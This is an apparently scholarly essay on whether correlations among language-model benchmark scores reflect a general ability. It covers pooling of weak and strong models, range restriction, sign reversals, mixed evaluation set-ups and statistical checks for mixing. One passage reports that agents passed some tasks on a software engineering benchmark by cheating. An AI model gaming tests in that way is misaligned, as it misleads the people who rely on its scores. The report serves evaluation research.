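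Copying some models more than others also changes how much weight each model gets. Suppose that exact copies of one model fill half the table and 99 unrelated models share the other half equally. The effective sample size, usually calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, is then about four models. If the copied model happens to score two standard deviations above the others' average on two unrelated tests, those tests correlate at about 0.67 in the table. If it scores two standard deviations above average on one test and two below on the other, they correlate at about −0.67. These errors would cancel out across many such tables, but an analyst usually has only one.

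Real fine-tunes are not exact copies, so the effective sample is larger than this calculation suggests. They can also add their own pattern to the scores. If tuning a base model for chat improves its instruction following and harms its mathematics, a family with hundreds of chat versions will give that trade-off far more weight than a family with two.

### Range restriction

The natural way to check a pooled correlation is to recompute it within each group. But narrowing the range of test takers, which statisticians call range restriction, also lowers correlations, even if a single relation holds throughout.

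Suppose two tests correlate at r, and an analyst keeps only models from a narrower range on the first test, so that its standard deviation shrinks to a fraction u of its old value. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, selection changes neither the slope nor the scatter. In the original standard units, the second score is r times the first plus a remainder with a variance of 1 − r². Before selection the line contributes r² to the second test's variance, and afterwards it contributes r²u². The new correlation is

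r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r = 0.8 and the spread is halved, this gives 0.4/√0.52, or about 0.55.

Grouping models by size or date can reduce the correlation much further, because it narrows the range of scores on both tests at once. Suppose one factor with equal loadings produces a correlation of r, and grouping narrows only the range of this factor. The variance in each test that the factor doesn't explain stays at 1 − r. If both tests' standard deviations shrink to a fraction u of their original values, the correlation becomes 1 − (1 − r)/u². Halving both standard deviations then reduces a correlation of 0.8 to 0.2.

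In the example of weak and strong models, the variance of each test falls from 5 in the pooled table to 1 within each group, so u² is 0.2 and the formula gives a correlation of exactly 0. A single factor would therefore produce the same table if all the strong models had one value on it and all the weak models had another. The lack of correlation within the groups shows that general strength does not vary there, but the difference between the groups could still be real.

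*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) showed this sensitivity to range using more than 50 benchmarks and over 200 models. It compared sets of models adjacent in rank with random sets of the same size. Benchmarks agreed less about the adjacent models, and the difference grew as the sets became smaller. Agreement also fell towards the top of the rankings. Part of the reason is measurement error, because two benchmarks cannot agree reliably about the top three models if one of them cannot reliably separate those models. Perlitz and colleagues recommended sampling models at random from the whole range, which makes the estimates more stable but also includes all the between-group covariance. They also advised reporting agreement among closely ranked models, which helps show how much of the overall agreement depends on large differences in strength.

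A further problem is that grouping test takers by their scores lowers the correlations within each group. *Pothead or pot smoker?*, a study of cannabis dependence, grouped 1,474 people by how many of seven symptoms they had. The average correlation between the symptoms was 0.25 across the whole sample, but only 0.03 among the 291 people with three or more symptoms and 0.03 among the other 1,183. This pattern closely resembles the two-group example, but it could appear even if a single factor produced all the symptoms, because among people with similar counts, anyone who has one symptom tends to have fewer of the others.

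The same caution applies to models grouped by their average benchmark score. Sha and Zhao sorted 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks, by their combined score and analysed them 500 at a time. They measured effective dimensionality, which is 1 when one component captures all the variance and 6 when six components share it equally. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. For all the models together, it was about 1.7.

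If pooling alone created the common factor, it is hard to explain why one component was more dominant among the upper-middle models than in the full table. This evidence isn't decisive, because effective dimensionality ignores the sign of correlations, so a strong trade-off between benchmarks can also make it low. However, Sha and Zhao report that correlations became more positive as models became stronger. The result for the strongest models suggests that one number describes them less well, which Sha and Zhao attribute to differences in how developers train them.

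### Correlations that change sign

A negative correlation within a group is harder to attribute to range restriction than a low one, because neither formula for range restriction can turn a positive correlation negative. Selecting models by their total score can, however. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, describe how an association in a population may reverse within its subgroups. By the law of total covariance, this happens when the between-group covariance has the opposite sign to the within-group covariance and is larger in magnitude. Kievit and colleagues argue that the paradox is most likely when people draw conclusions about subgroups from a population, or about individuals from a subgroup.

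An early example in machine learning came from a contest to predict how well image-recognition networks would perform on new data. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied alpha, a measure computed from a network's weights. Their theory predicts that better networks have lower alpha. One of the contest's two tasks had four subgroups of networks, each with a fixed number of layers. In every subgroup, networks with lower alpha tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations between −0.25 and −0.87. But accuracy rose with alpha when the subgroups were pooled, so an analyst who saw only the pooled data would have concluded that the theory had the relationship backwards.

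Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, asked whether language models transfer skills better between languages that they represent similarly. They trained three models to recognise names in one African language and tested them on another, for 132 ordered pairs of languages. Similarity and performance correlated at between 0.37 and 0.60 within each model, but at −0.18 across all 396 results. The pooled correlation was negative because one model, AfriBERTa, had the highest average similarity and the lowest average performance, while another, Serengeti, had the lowest similarity and the highest performance.

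Unlike the two earlier cases, the reversal that Sha and Zhao found is between two benchmarks. Across the 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) correlated at about +0.5, but in a subset of 188 models with detailed public scores, they correlated at −0.64. All 15 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated in the full table, while six were significantly negative in the subset. The subset kept some common structure, since two other benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, still correlated at 0.96.

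Sha and Zhao attribute the change of sign largely to model size, because the subset has a different mix of small and large models, but their own controls suggest that size is not the full explanation. With size held constant, the correlation between MATH and MuSR was still +0.32 in the full table and −0.625 in the subset. Among the subset's 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, it was −0.68. Sha and Zhao suggest that selection and training style also matter. The subset over-represents well-known models, and if a model can become well known by excelling at either skill, well-known models that are weak at one will tend to be strong at the other. The negative correlation may therefore be partly due to selection, and it should not be read as a general trade-off between mathematics and story reasoning.

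### Whether the pooled factor is an artefact

Pooling models of very different strength creates a correlation between their benchmark scores, much as pooling children aged 5 to 15 creates one between shoe size and vocabulary. Shoe size helps predict vocabulary across that age range because both increase with age, but we shouldn't expect the eight-year-olds with the biggest feet to know the most words. Newer and larger models are better at most things, so the pooled factor describes a real difference between models. It doesn't follow that a single factor also explains the differences between models of equal strength.

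Pooling therefore does less harm to the claim that one number can summarise the scores than to the other two claims people make for a general factor. Sha and Zhao show how the quality of such a summary depends on the population. If two tests correlate at r, no total with positive weights can correlate with both at more than √[(1 + r)/2]. This ceiling is 0.87 in the full table, where MATH and MuSR correlate at 0.5, and 0.42 in the subset of 188 models. A combined score could therefore track both skills well across the whole leaderboard but be a poor guide to either within the subset.

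Between-group covariance cannot support the claim that the same structure holds inside every group. The claim of a single cause is harder to judge. Scale is a plausible common cause, because training a larger model on more data tends to improve many skills together. Release date is instead a proxy for everything that developers changed between one generation of models and the next, which may include separate work on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. If each new generation improves in all three, the scores will correlate across generations even if the improvements are unrelated.

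Whether to remove size before looking for a general factor depends on this causal question. Kearns regards a dominant factor that mostly tracks size as a problem, because an analyst who wants to measure a capability ends up measuring a design choice that was already known. But if larger models score better because they are more capable in general, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts much of the capability the analyst hoped to find. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, argues that the choice between a pooled and an adjusted estimate is a causal one, which statistical criteria cannot settle. Martin and Mahoney observe that both associations are often correct, depending on what one wants to know. Someone deciding whether to replace a 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger needs the pooled correlation, while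 someone choosing between two models of the same size needs the correlation among models of that size.

Evidence from human intelligence suggests that pooling different groups has a modest effect on the general factor. Most of the general factor that Cox and colleagues found remained after they corrected for age and sex. *Variations in cognitive abilities across the life course*, which covers more than 40,000 people in Britain, found that the factor had a similar strength across most of the adult lifespan. Neither result can be assumed to hold for AI models, because successive generations of models may be much further apart in ability than successive generations of people.

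## How AI evaluation differs from people answering random items

The model of mixed prompt sets comes from human testing, where different people often answer different questions. AI models can usually all answer the same questions, so random selection rarely puts unrelated questions into one column of scores. Mixing more often occurs because several groups run a benchmark with different prompts, tools or task lists and publish the results under one name.

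### Why people get different items

Large studies give each person only some of the items mainly because of time. In *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, Gonzalez and Rutkowski describe the 2007 round of TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science. Its eighth-grade mathematics test had 215 items, each taking one to four minutes. The organisers divided the items into 14 blocks and gave each pupil two of them. This design, called matrix sampling, covers a wide syllabus and gives good estimates for groups of pupils, but it measures each individual less precisely. A longer test would tire the pupils and deter some schools, which take part voluntarily.

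People also remember questions. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, notes that researchers who track abilities over time may not repeat items, so they draw a fresh sample from the same population of items on each occasion. That population may be an item bank (a large stored collection of questions) or all the questions a program could generate from one template.

Adaptive tests choose items based on the answers so far. In one design that Gonzalez and Rutkowski describe, everyone starts with a block of average difficulty, and those who do well get a harder block next. This saves time and makes it harder to pass questions on to later test takers.

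None of these methods has to mix different questions in one column. The TIMSS organisers know which pupil answered which item, so they can give each item its own column and leave a cell blank where a pupil wasn't given the item. However, each TIMSS block appears in only two booklets, so pupils take only 14 of the 91 possible pairs of blocks together. For the other 77 pairs, nobody can directly compute correlations between items in one block and items in the other. A balanced design with seven blocks, three to a booklet, covers all 21 pairs. The problem that Beauducel and Hilger analyse arises only when the selection is blind, meaning that the analyst arranges the scores as if everyone had answered the same items.

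*Exploring the impact of randomized item selection on content sampling error* (2024) compared fixed and randomised questionnaires on environmental behaviour. Some respondents received fixed ten-item questionnaires, with one item from each of ten areas of behaviour. For the others, the researchers drew each item at random from a pool of ten for that area. The randomised questionnaires covered more content but correlated less with one another, because their scores contained more item and residual variance. This agrees with the model of mixed sets, in which differences in difficulty lower the correlations.

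### Shared and separate set-ups

A crossed leaderboard, where one organisation gives every model the same items under the same conditions, is the AI evaluation design closest to an ordinary exam. Epoch AI does this for several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It asks every model to reason step by step, adds no other standing instructions and runs most models 16 times. All the scores in a benchmark's column therefore come from the same questions, but pooling strong and weak models can still create correlations.

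Even here, test conditions can vary unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested the same open models through different hosting companies, some of which returned empty or cut-off answers. One host did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, and scores through that host were the same at all three effort levels.

Tables compiled from developers' own reports allow much more mixing, because each developer chooses its own set-up. R&D World (2026) compared Anthropic and OpenAI models using figures from the two companies' own documents. The row for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks in a computer terminal, includes a score of 83.4 "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own agent software. It also includes scores of 88.0 and 84.3 for two Anthropic models with the same underlying weights. For the model that scored 84.3, a safety filter sometimes passed tasks to a weaker model partway through.

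Few developers remove such differences by rerunning their competitors' models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 randomly sampled technical reports on open models and found eight whose developers had rerun the comparison models under one set-up. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. Repeating the runs is the usual way to check, but about 94% of the results did not state the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

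Researchers have measured several of these effects separately. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta. Its two published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, came from different evaluation harnesses, the software that builds the prompts and marks the answers. Epoch AI compared scaffolds, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources.

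| What changed | Benchmark and model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harness | MMLU, LLaMA 65B | 48.8 or 63.7 |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | up to 11% |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15% |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0, a Claude model | 6 points |

Differences in how tests are run are now a bigger problem for agents than for simple question answering. Epoch AI found that four popular evaluation libraries each used a different prompt for GPQA Diamond, but developers' scores on the benchmark matched those from independent runs. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one recent model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain on such a short test.

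A change of set-up can alter scores without changing which ability a test measures. If a better scaffold added ten points to every model's score, for example, the correlations would stay the same. But a set-up can also change what a test measures, as Anthropic's experiment shows. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models first install a large collection of statistical software, while others write the necessary mathematics from scratch. Installing the software works under generous memory limits, but under tight ones it fails before the model has written any of its solution. Tight limits therefore favour models that program economically, while generous limits favour models that use heavy tools well.

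Sometimes even the items differ between runs of the same benchmark. Batzner and colleagues reran a set of benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared their results with the official records question by question. For one benchmark, the same procedure had selected different examples because a data processing step had changed the order of the rows.

How differing set-ups affect a general factor depends on whether a developer's set-up helps on one benchmark or on many. Suppose two benchmarks, scored in standard units, correlate at r when every model uses the same set-up. Each developer's own set-up then adds a bonus that has variance v and is unrelated to the model's strength. If the bonuses on the two benchmarks are unrelated, they add only noise, and the correlation falls to r/(1 + v). If each developer gets the same bonus on both, it rises to (r + v)/(1 + v). With r = 0.5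 and v = 0.2, the correlations are 0.42 and 0.58. Good agent software probably helps on several coding benchmarks but does little for multiple-choice science, so differing set-ups seem more likely to create a coding factor than a general one.

### Rows answered by more than one model

Mixing can also occur within a single model's row of scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had filters that blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, evaluators could count a blocked question as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, an independent tester, published scores for both methods. On GPQA Diamond, the two models together scored 93.18%. Fable 5 alone scored 55.56%, which partly reflects the filter because blocked questions counted as failures.

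These filters affect some of a model's scores more than others. Vals AI's overall index for the same model fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. A single low science score lowers the correlation between science and the other benchmarks, which weakens any general factor. A later model's filters had an intermediate effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% with help from older models and 79.03% when the assisted tasks count as failures.

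### Arenas, changing benchmarks and personas

In a preference arena, the users supply the questions. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site calculates one rating per model from all the votes. The two models in a contest get the same prompt, but across contests each model gets a different sample of prompts, which range from coding problems to requests for poems.

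The rating is a total over thousands of prompts, although this setup resembles giving each test taker items from a mix of sets. If the site assigns models to visitors at random, all models active at the same time face much the same mixture of prompts, and their ratings measure the same blend of skills. The mixture is more likely to differ between models that were active in different periods if users' interests changed in between. An overall rating is also a single column of scores, so it can contribute to a general factor only when an analyst combines it with other benchmarks or splits it by topic.

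When a benchmark changes over time, models can end up scored on different tasks, which is closer to giving each test taker a separate set of items. Snorkel AI (2026) runs a software engineering benchmark with 100 tasks. After finding that agents had passed some tasks by cheating, it limited the default leaderboard to the 88 tasks on which no agent had cheated, and some scores shifted. The leaderboard remains consistent because all its models now have scores on the same 88 tasks. But an analyst who copied the old scores and later added new models would have some scores based on 100 tasks and others based on 88 in the same column.

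In that case the lists overlap so much that the damage would probably be small. The risk would be greater for a benchmark that replaced most of its questions each year, especially if nobody retested the older models. Models released in different years would then have answered different questions, and any change in difficulty would add to the differences between generations.

An adaptive AI benchmark would save money by giving strong models hard items and weak models easy ones. The percentage of correct answers would then be a poor way to compare models, since two models could both score 60% on items of very different difficulty. Testers handle this with item response theory, which estimates each item's difficulty and each test taker's ability on a common scale. The usual version assumes that all the items measure a single ability. Its estimates are useful for ranking models, but they are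 not evidence of a single ability, because the method assumes one from the start.

Some researchers create many respondents from one model by giving it persona prompts, such as an instruction to answer as a shy librarian or a confident salesman. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) discuss this practice and say that researchers have not agreed on whether a model counts as an individual or a population. In earlier work with such personas, Sühr's group found that answers to personality questionnaires did not vary together the way people's answers do.

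Every persona can answer every item, so the columns need not mix prompt sets. The rows are the problem, because a thousand personas are a thousand instructions to one model, and a factor among them describes how that model responds to instructions. This variation resembles the day-to-day changes within one person that Schmiedek and colleagues measured, which had a different structure from the differences between people. The researcher also chooses the personas. If half are cheerful and half gloomy, all the questions related to mood will correlate with one another, for the same reason that benchmark scores correlate when weak and strong models are pooled.

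### Where the human analogy fails

A testing programme can draw a random sample of pupils from a country's schools, but there is no comparable way to sample language models. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has defined the population such a sample should represent. Leaderboards are also less varied than they look because they include near-duplicate models. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems.

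Krakauer describes other ways models differ from a sample of people. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same internet text as their competitors use, and optimise it for known benchmarks. Designers of new benchmarks also know what current models can do. A correlation between two benchmarks may therefore partly reflect how companies choose their targets, which has no close counterpart in testing schoolchildren.

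AI evaluations also often have many more items than test-takers. De Boeck's main example has 316 students and 24 items, or about 13 people per item. Krakauer's table has 39 models, while MMLU alone has 1,763 questions about law. With so many items, a model's average score on a benchmark depends little on luck on individual questions. But more questions cannot make up for a shortage of models. After the analyst subtracts the column averages, a table with 39 rows has at most 38 independent patterns of variation, however many columns it has.

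The small number of models makes individual correlations unreliable. Krakauer's main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of its core benchmarks. With 19 independently drawn models, two unrelated benchmarks would still have a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 about one time in eleven. Models that share data and ancestors provide less information than independent draws, so the real uncertainty is greater.

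De Boeck argues that the best statistical model for measuring individuals treats the people as fixed and the items as a random sample, because the aim is to generalise to other items. This approach suits AI evaluation well when evaluators want to compare a few particular AI models. But a general factor describes how models differ from one another, so testing for one requires a large and varied set of models. Evaluators have plenty of evidence for generalising across questions, but much less for generalising across models.

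The most useful difference is that a model can answer every item, since it does not tire and, in a fresh session, has no memory of the previous question. Researchers can therefore measure whether two prompt sets are related by giving both to every model and correlating the totals. An analyst working from a mixed table of human results may have to guess at this relation. In the earlier example, measuring it would mean giving everyone both the spelling test and the test of memory for faces.

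The measurement still describes only the models in the sample, so pooling weak and strong models can inflate the correlation. Collecting the scores can also be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some tests are unavailable for particular models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning problems secret, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days.

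Researchers can also intervene on a model in ways that are impossible with people. Sühr and colleagues mention changing the order of the answer options and observing the effect on the same model, or giving all models extra training on the type of task in the test so that they start with similar preparation. To measure the effect of answer order in people, researchers have to compare different people or wait for the same person to forget the questions.

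### Models that score well for different reasons

Even when every model answers the same questions, their scores can measure different things. One model may do well throughout because it saw many of the answers in training, another because it always follows the required answer format, and a third because it reasons well. This is the closest AI counterpart to one set per test taker, and it resembles the earlier case of people who interpret the same questions differently.

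The analogy is not exact, because these causes usually combine. If a model puts a share a of its answers in the right format and gets a share k of those right, its score is a × k. Suppose the values of k on two benchmarks are unrelated, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on each. If half the models lose 40% of their answers to bad formatting on both benchmarks and the other half lose none, the scores correlate at 0.68, so formatting alone would create a strong general factor.

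Losses of that size have occurred. Epoch AI reports that Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 each scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. This happened because answers in the wrong format received no points. Even a model that guessed every answer would have to lose 40% of its answers this way to score 15%. These were fairly small models, and Epoch AI says the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests. The results also cover only one benchmark, but many benchmarks extract answers in similar ways, so the same models probably lost marks elsewhere.

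Personality questionnaires provide evidence that a model's answering habits can extend across subjects. They include opposite statements, such as "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", and scorers reverse the answers to one of the two. Sühr and colleagues report that even some larger models appear to give the same answer to both. If some models tend to agree with everything and others to disagree, their answers before reversal will correlate even between unrelated traits, and the resulting factor would measure a tendency to agree.

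The evidence that leaked answers distort scores is weaker than the evidence for formatting, which has demonstrably pushed some models' scores below chance. Epoch AI warns that models may have seen benchmark questions during training. It considers this especially important for MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of the MATH benchmark, because many models have had extra training on similar material. But a warning about one benchmark does not show that a model's scores are inflated on all of them. Leaks should affect old public tests more than new or private ones, so they would inflate scores on some benchmarks and not others. It is therefore still a conjecture that a general factor represents leaked answers for some models and reasoning for others.

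## Which checks can detect mixing

Score tables from mixed and unmixed populations can produce the same correlations, so correlations, the usual evidence for a general factor, cannot rule out mixing. Checks that can detect mixing use the full distribution of scores, a record of which questions each model answered, or facts about the models, such as their size, release date and ancestry.

### Statistics that do not settle the question

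Positive correlations and a dominant first component are the weakest evidence for a general factor, because pooling weak and strong models can create both even when no two tests are correlated within either group.

Parallel analysis can test whether a factor is noise, but it can't detect mixing. It compares a table of scores with random tables of the same size whose columns are unrelated, and keeps a factor only if it captures more variance than chance would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 language models and ten benchmarks, using data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. That factor is very unlikely to be noise, but pooling could still have produced it. If two equal groups of models were 3.5 within-group standard deviations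 apart on every benchmark, with unrelated scores inside each group, parallel analysis would also keep exactly one factor, and it would account for 75% of the variance.

Item-total correlations, which relate the answers on one question to the total score, have a similar weakness. The total includes the question itself, so some correlation is inevitable. Each of 25 unrelated questions with equal variance correlates with the total at 0.2. If a computer fills 20 slots at random from two unrelated prompt sets with loadings of λ = 0.9, each slot correlates with the total at 0.66, the same as with a single set and a loading of 0.64.

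*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses correlations of this kind to find faulty questions. Benchmarks commonly report a model's average score. If that average contains all the information about the model's ability in its answers, the benchmark must measure a single ability and follow the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Every pair of questions should then correlate positively, as should each question and the total, so a question that breaks this pattern may be faulty.

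They applied the method to nine benchmarks, each with results from 40 to 91 models, and experts examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had flaws. In one mathematics question, for example, the marking software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

This success shows that the assumption of one ability is useful for finding errors. It doesn't show that the assumption is true, because Truong and colleagues show that several positively related skills would also produce positive correlations, provided that no skill makes any question harder. They cite Beauducel and Hilger's warning that item-total correlations can look substantial even when subgroups answer entirely different sets of items. They add that a low correlation may come from a mixture instead of a faulty question.

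Their method worked better with more models and more varied ones, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. This helps to find faulty questions, but a more varied pool also has more between-group covariance, which makes positive correlations weaker evidence of a general factor.

Formal tests of whether a set of questions measures one ability can fail in small samples. In *Detecting Heterogeneity in Logistic Regression Models*, Balázs, Hidegkuti and De Boeck simulated tables of 200 people's answers to 32 pass-or-fail questions. They tried several methods, including DIMTEST, which compares two subsets of questions among people who did equally well on a third subset. When people differed on a second dimension as well as in general ability, DIMTEST missed the second dimension in 259 of 400 tables. It also gave false positives in 57 of 500 tables that had no second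 dimension.

A method that used the known features of each question did much better. It estimated whether two answers agreed more often when the questions shared a feature. Balázs and colleagues could not always use its significance test, because the estimation often failed. In the runs where the test worked, it detected all 40 real effects and gave one false positive in 120 cases. The comparison suggests that a record of where each question came from can be more useful than a sophisticated analysis of unlabelled scores.

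### The Beauducel–Hilger index

Beauducel and Hilger designed an index for the case where that record is missing. It applies to prompt sets mixed within test takers, and it uses the shape of the scatterplot for two columns:

1. Standardise the two columns, giving scores z₁ and z₂ with a correlation of r.
2. Convert each test taker's pair of scores into two component scores. The first is (z₁ + z₂) / √(2 + 2r), which measures how well the test taker did overall. The second is (z₁ − z₂) / √(2 − 2r), which measures how much the two scores differ. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated.
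3. Count the test takers who are more than one standard deviation from the average on both components, in either direction, and divide by the total number.
4. Compare this share with the shares in at least 100 simulated tables that have the same size and correlation but only one factor. If the observed share is below the 5th percentile of the simulated ones, conclude that the columns mix different sets.

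If there is one factor and scores are normally distributed, the two components are independent. Each has about a 31.73% chance of being more than one standard deviation from its average, so we would expect both to be that far from average about 10.1% of the time (0.3173 × 0.3173).

Mixing lowers this share. Suppose two unrelated sets have λ = 0.9. For half the test takers, both questions come from the same set, so the scores correlate at 0.81 and rarely differ much. Only 2.9% of these test takers are far from the average on both components. For the other half, the questions come from different sets, so the scores are unrelated and the share is 10.4%. The average is 6.6%, the same as the mean in Beauducel and Hilger's simulations.

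They drew 1,000 samples for each combination of sample size, loading and number of sets, and recorded how often the index detected the mixture:

| Prompt sets | λ | Correlation between columns | 250 test takers | 500 test takers | 1,000 test takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, unrelated | 0.7 | 0.25 | 11% | 19% | 28% |
| Two, unrelated | 0.8 | 0.32 | 26% | 41% | 69% |
| Two, unrelated | 0.9 | 0.41 | 66% | 90% | 99% |
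| Three, unrelated | 0.9 | 0.27 | 44% | 70% | 95% |
| Two, correlated at 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 25% | 48% | 76% |

When there was only one set, the index gave a false positive 3 to 5% of the time, so a detection rate of 11% is not much better than chance. The index works well only if the sets are unrelated, the questions have very high loadings and the sample is large. When the abilities behind the sets correlated at 0.4, the detection rate never exceeded 76%, even with 1,000 test takers.

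Tables of AI models are usually much smaller. Among 150 independent models, about 15 should be far from the average on both components if there is a single factor, and about ten if there are two unrelated sets with λ = 0.9. Scaling the simulation's sampling error to this sample size gives a detection rate of about 50%. With 20 models, the expected counts are 2.0 and 1.3. A single factor would produce a count of zero about one time in ten, so no count could be low enough to meet the 5% threshold.

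Testing every pair of columns to make up for a small table creates false alarms. Ten columns form 45 pairs, and at a 5% threshold about two would fail the test by chance.

The index also needs graded scores, but most AI questions are marked only right or wrong. Suppose that half the models pass each of two questions. A model that passes both or fails both has a difference of zero, and a model that passes only one is exactly average overall. No model can be far from the average on both components, so the share is always zero and the index indicates mixing in every table. Benchmark totals are graded, but totals over many randomly mixed questions all measure nearly the same blend of abilities, so the index has little to detect.

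Scores near a ceiling cause a further problem. If the strongest models all score between 95 and 100%, they bunch together at the top of both columns while weaker models form a long tail. The scores are then not normally distributed, so 10.1% is the wrong figure to compare against even without mixing. The script that Beauducel and Hilger published has an option to build the simulated tables from the observed scores, which should reduce this problem, but the detection rates they report come from normally distributed scores.

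The index cannot detect two kinds of mixing. The first is one set per test taker, which can leave no trace in the scores, as shown earlier, so the expected share stays at 10.1%. The second is pooling models of different strength, which raises the share, while the index flags only shares that are too low. For two equal groups that are two standard deviations apart and have no internal correlation, the share rises to 11.9%.

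### Giving every model both prompt sets

An analyst who suspects that two prompt sets measure different things can check most directly by giving both sets to every model and correlating the total scores. This works for either arrangement of prompt sets, including one set per test taker. If the models are of similar strength, unrelated sets give a correlation near zero.

Measurement error can also lower the correlation. To correct for it, the analyst divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two totals' reliabilities. A total's reliability is its expected correlation with a second total from new questions of the same kind. If two totals each have a reliability of 0.75 and correlate at 0.6, the abilities behind them correlate at 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

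Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a large version of this check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, giving 53 AI models the same 56 benchmarks. Besides correlating the rankings, they tested pairs of benchmarks question by question. For each pair, they hid 20% of the answers and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one that gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and one that gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two statistical models predicted which hidden answers were right. If the one with separate abilities predicts no better, a single ability describes the pair just as well.

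Testing on hidden answers is a good safeguard, because a more flexible model can always fit its training data. But the method treats each benchmark as measuring one ability, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge is probably false for some benchmarks. A single ability can also predict answers well when test takers differ greatly in strength, so the check detects mixed prompt sets reliably only if the analyst also accounts for pooled test takers.

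The number of models also limits its precision. If 53 independent models gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.68. The 53 models in this study came from 31 families, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

### Comparing similar models

To check whether the correlations come from pooling models of different strength, an analyst can recompute them within groups of models of similar size or release date. Correlations that stay strong despite the narrower range cannot come only from differences between the groups. Weaker correlations are harder to interpret, because range restriction may have lowered them, as explained earlier.

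This check is very imprecise when groups are small. A correlation of 0.5 among ten models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. It is usually better to subtract each group's average from its models' scores and then correlate the remainders across all models at once. This gives a single average relation, so a positive correlation in one group and a negative one in another can cancel out.

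Grouping by developer addresses a different problem, which is that a company's agent software can raise its models' scores. If the company tests all its models with the same software, and the software adds the same bonus to each score, subtracting the company's average removes the bonus. The subtraction also removes any real lead that the company's models share. It fails if the company changed its software between releases, because the bonus then differs within the group.

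Size and date vary continuously, so an analyst can also control for them without forming groups. The usual method predicts each benchmark's scores from size and date, subtracts the predictions and correlates the remainders. With a single control variable, the result is

(r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √[(1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²)]

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with the control. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other and with the release date, the correlation falls to 0.16/0.36, or 0.44.

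Controlling for a poor proxy for model strength leaves much of the correlation that comes from pooling weak and strong models. Suppose that two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and have nothing else in common. They then correlate with each other at 0.81. An analyst who doesn't know the compute might control for the number of parameters instead. If the parameter count correlates with compute at 0.8, and with the benchmarks only through compute, it correlates with each benchmark at 0.72. Controlling for it still leaves a correlation of 0.61 between the benchmarks, although differences in compute produced all of the original correlation.

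Even the number of parameters is secret for many commercial models, so release date is the main control left. Controlling for size can also remove too much, for the causal reason discussed earlier.

### Factor models with known or unknown groups

A multi-group factor model tests whether the whole pattern of scores has the same structure in each group. The analyst fits the model to all the groups at once, first allowing each its own loadings, then requiring equal loadings, and finally also requiring equal intercepts. An intercept is the score the model predicts for a test taker whose factor value is zero. If the fit becomes much worse at some step, the groups differ in the parameters that step made equal. Sühr and colleagues call this perhaps the most important way to check whether a test works the same way in people and in language models.

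This method separates covariance within groups from differences between group averages. In the earlier example of weak and strong models, the loadings would be near zero within both groups, showing that the pooled factor came entirely from the difference between their averages.

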